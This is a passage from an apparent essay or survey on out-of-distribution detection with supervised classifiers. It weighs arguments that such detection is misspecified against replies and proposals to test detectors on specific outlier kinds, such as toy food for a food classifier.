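Li and colleagues conclude that using supervised classifiers for OOD detection is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". The conference version, *Position*, makes the same argument, and the extended version adds that density models also have fundamental limitations. A classifier's features show whether an input is unusual for the training task, and its logits show how uncertain the label is, but neither gives the probability that the input comes from another distribution. A better score cannot recover a difference that the network never learned, and the feature directions that matter for detection depend on outliers that nobody has seen yet.

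The best reply is that the right question can't be answered without further assumptions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is an outlier depends on how likely that input is among outliers, which ID data can't tell us. The fox and lynx example applies to any algorithm that uses only those features and has no outliers to learn from. Li and colleagues want methods that are at least designed to estimate this probability, but such methods would also have to assume something about the outliers. The objection therefore applies to every detector trained on ID data alone, and is not a reason to prefer some other kind. It is still partly valid against ordinary classifiers, because they can discard differences, such as that between cats and dogs, that a more broadly trained network would keep.

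Fang and colleagues more moderately recommend designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work universally. On this view, a supervised detector is useful for the kinds of outlier that fit its assumptions. Detectors do reasonably well in practice, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the impossibility results do not assume.

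The strongest objection to this second view is that developers often can't predict which outliers will arrive, and even when they can, they often can't check the assumptions. For example, nobody knows the distance $\tau$ between food photographs and all the other images that people might upload. A detector that works on selfies and screenshots may fail on another kind of image, and its users will not know that the image is outside the range the detector can handle.

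Developers can test a claim about specific kinds of outliers. The developers of a food classifier, for example, might claim that their detector rejects selfies, screenshots and toy food, and collect a few hundred images of each. If a probe separates all three from real food but the detector accepts most of the toys, they can look for a better score or train on examples of toys. If linear and nonlinear probes at several layers all fail on the toys, they need a different network or should remove toy food from the claim.
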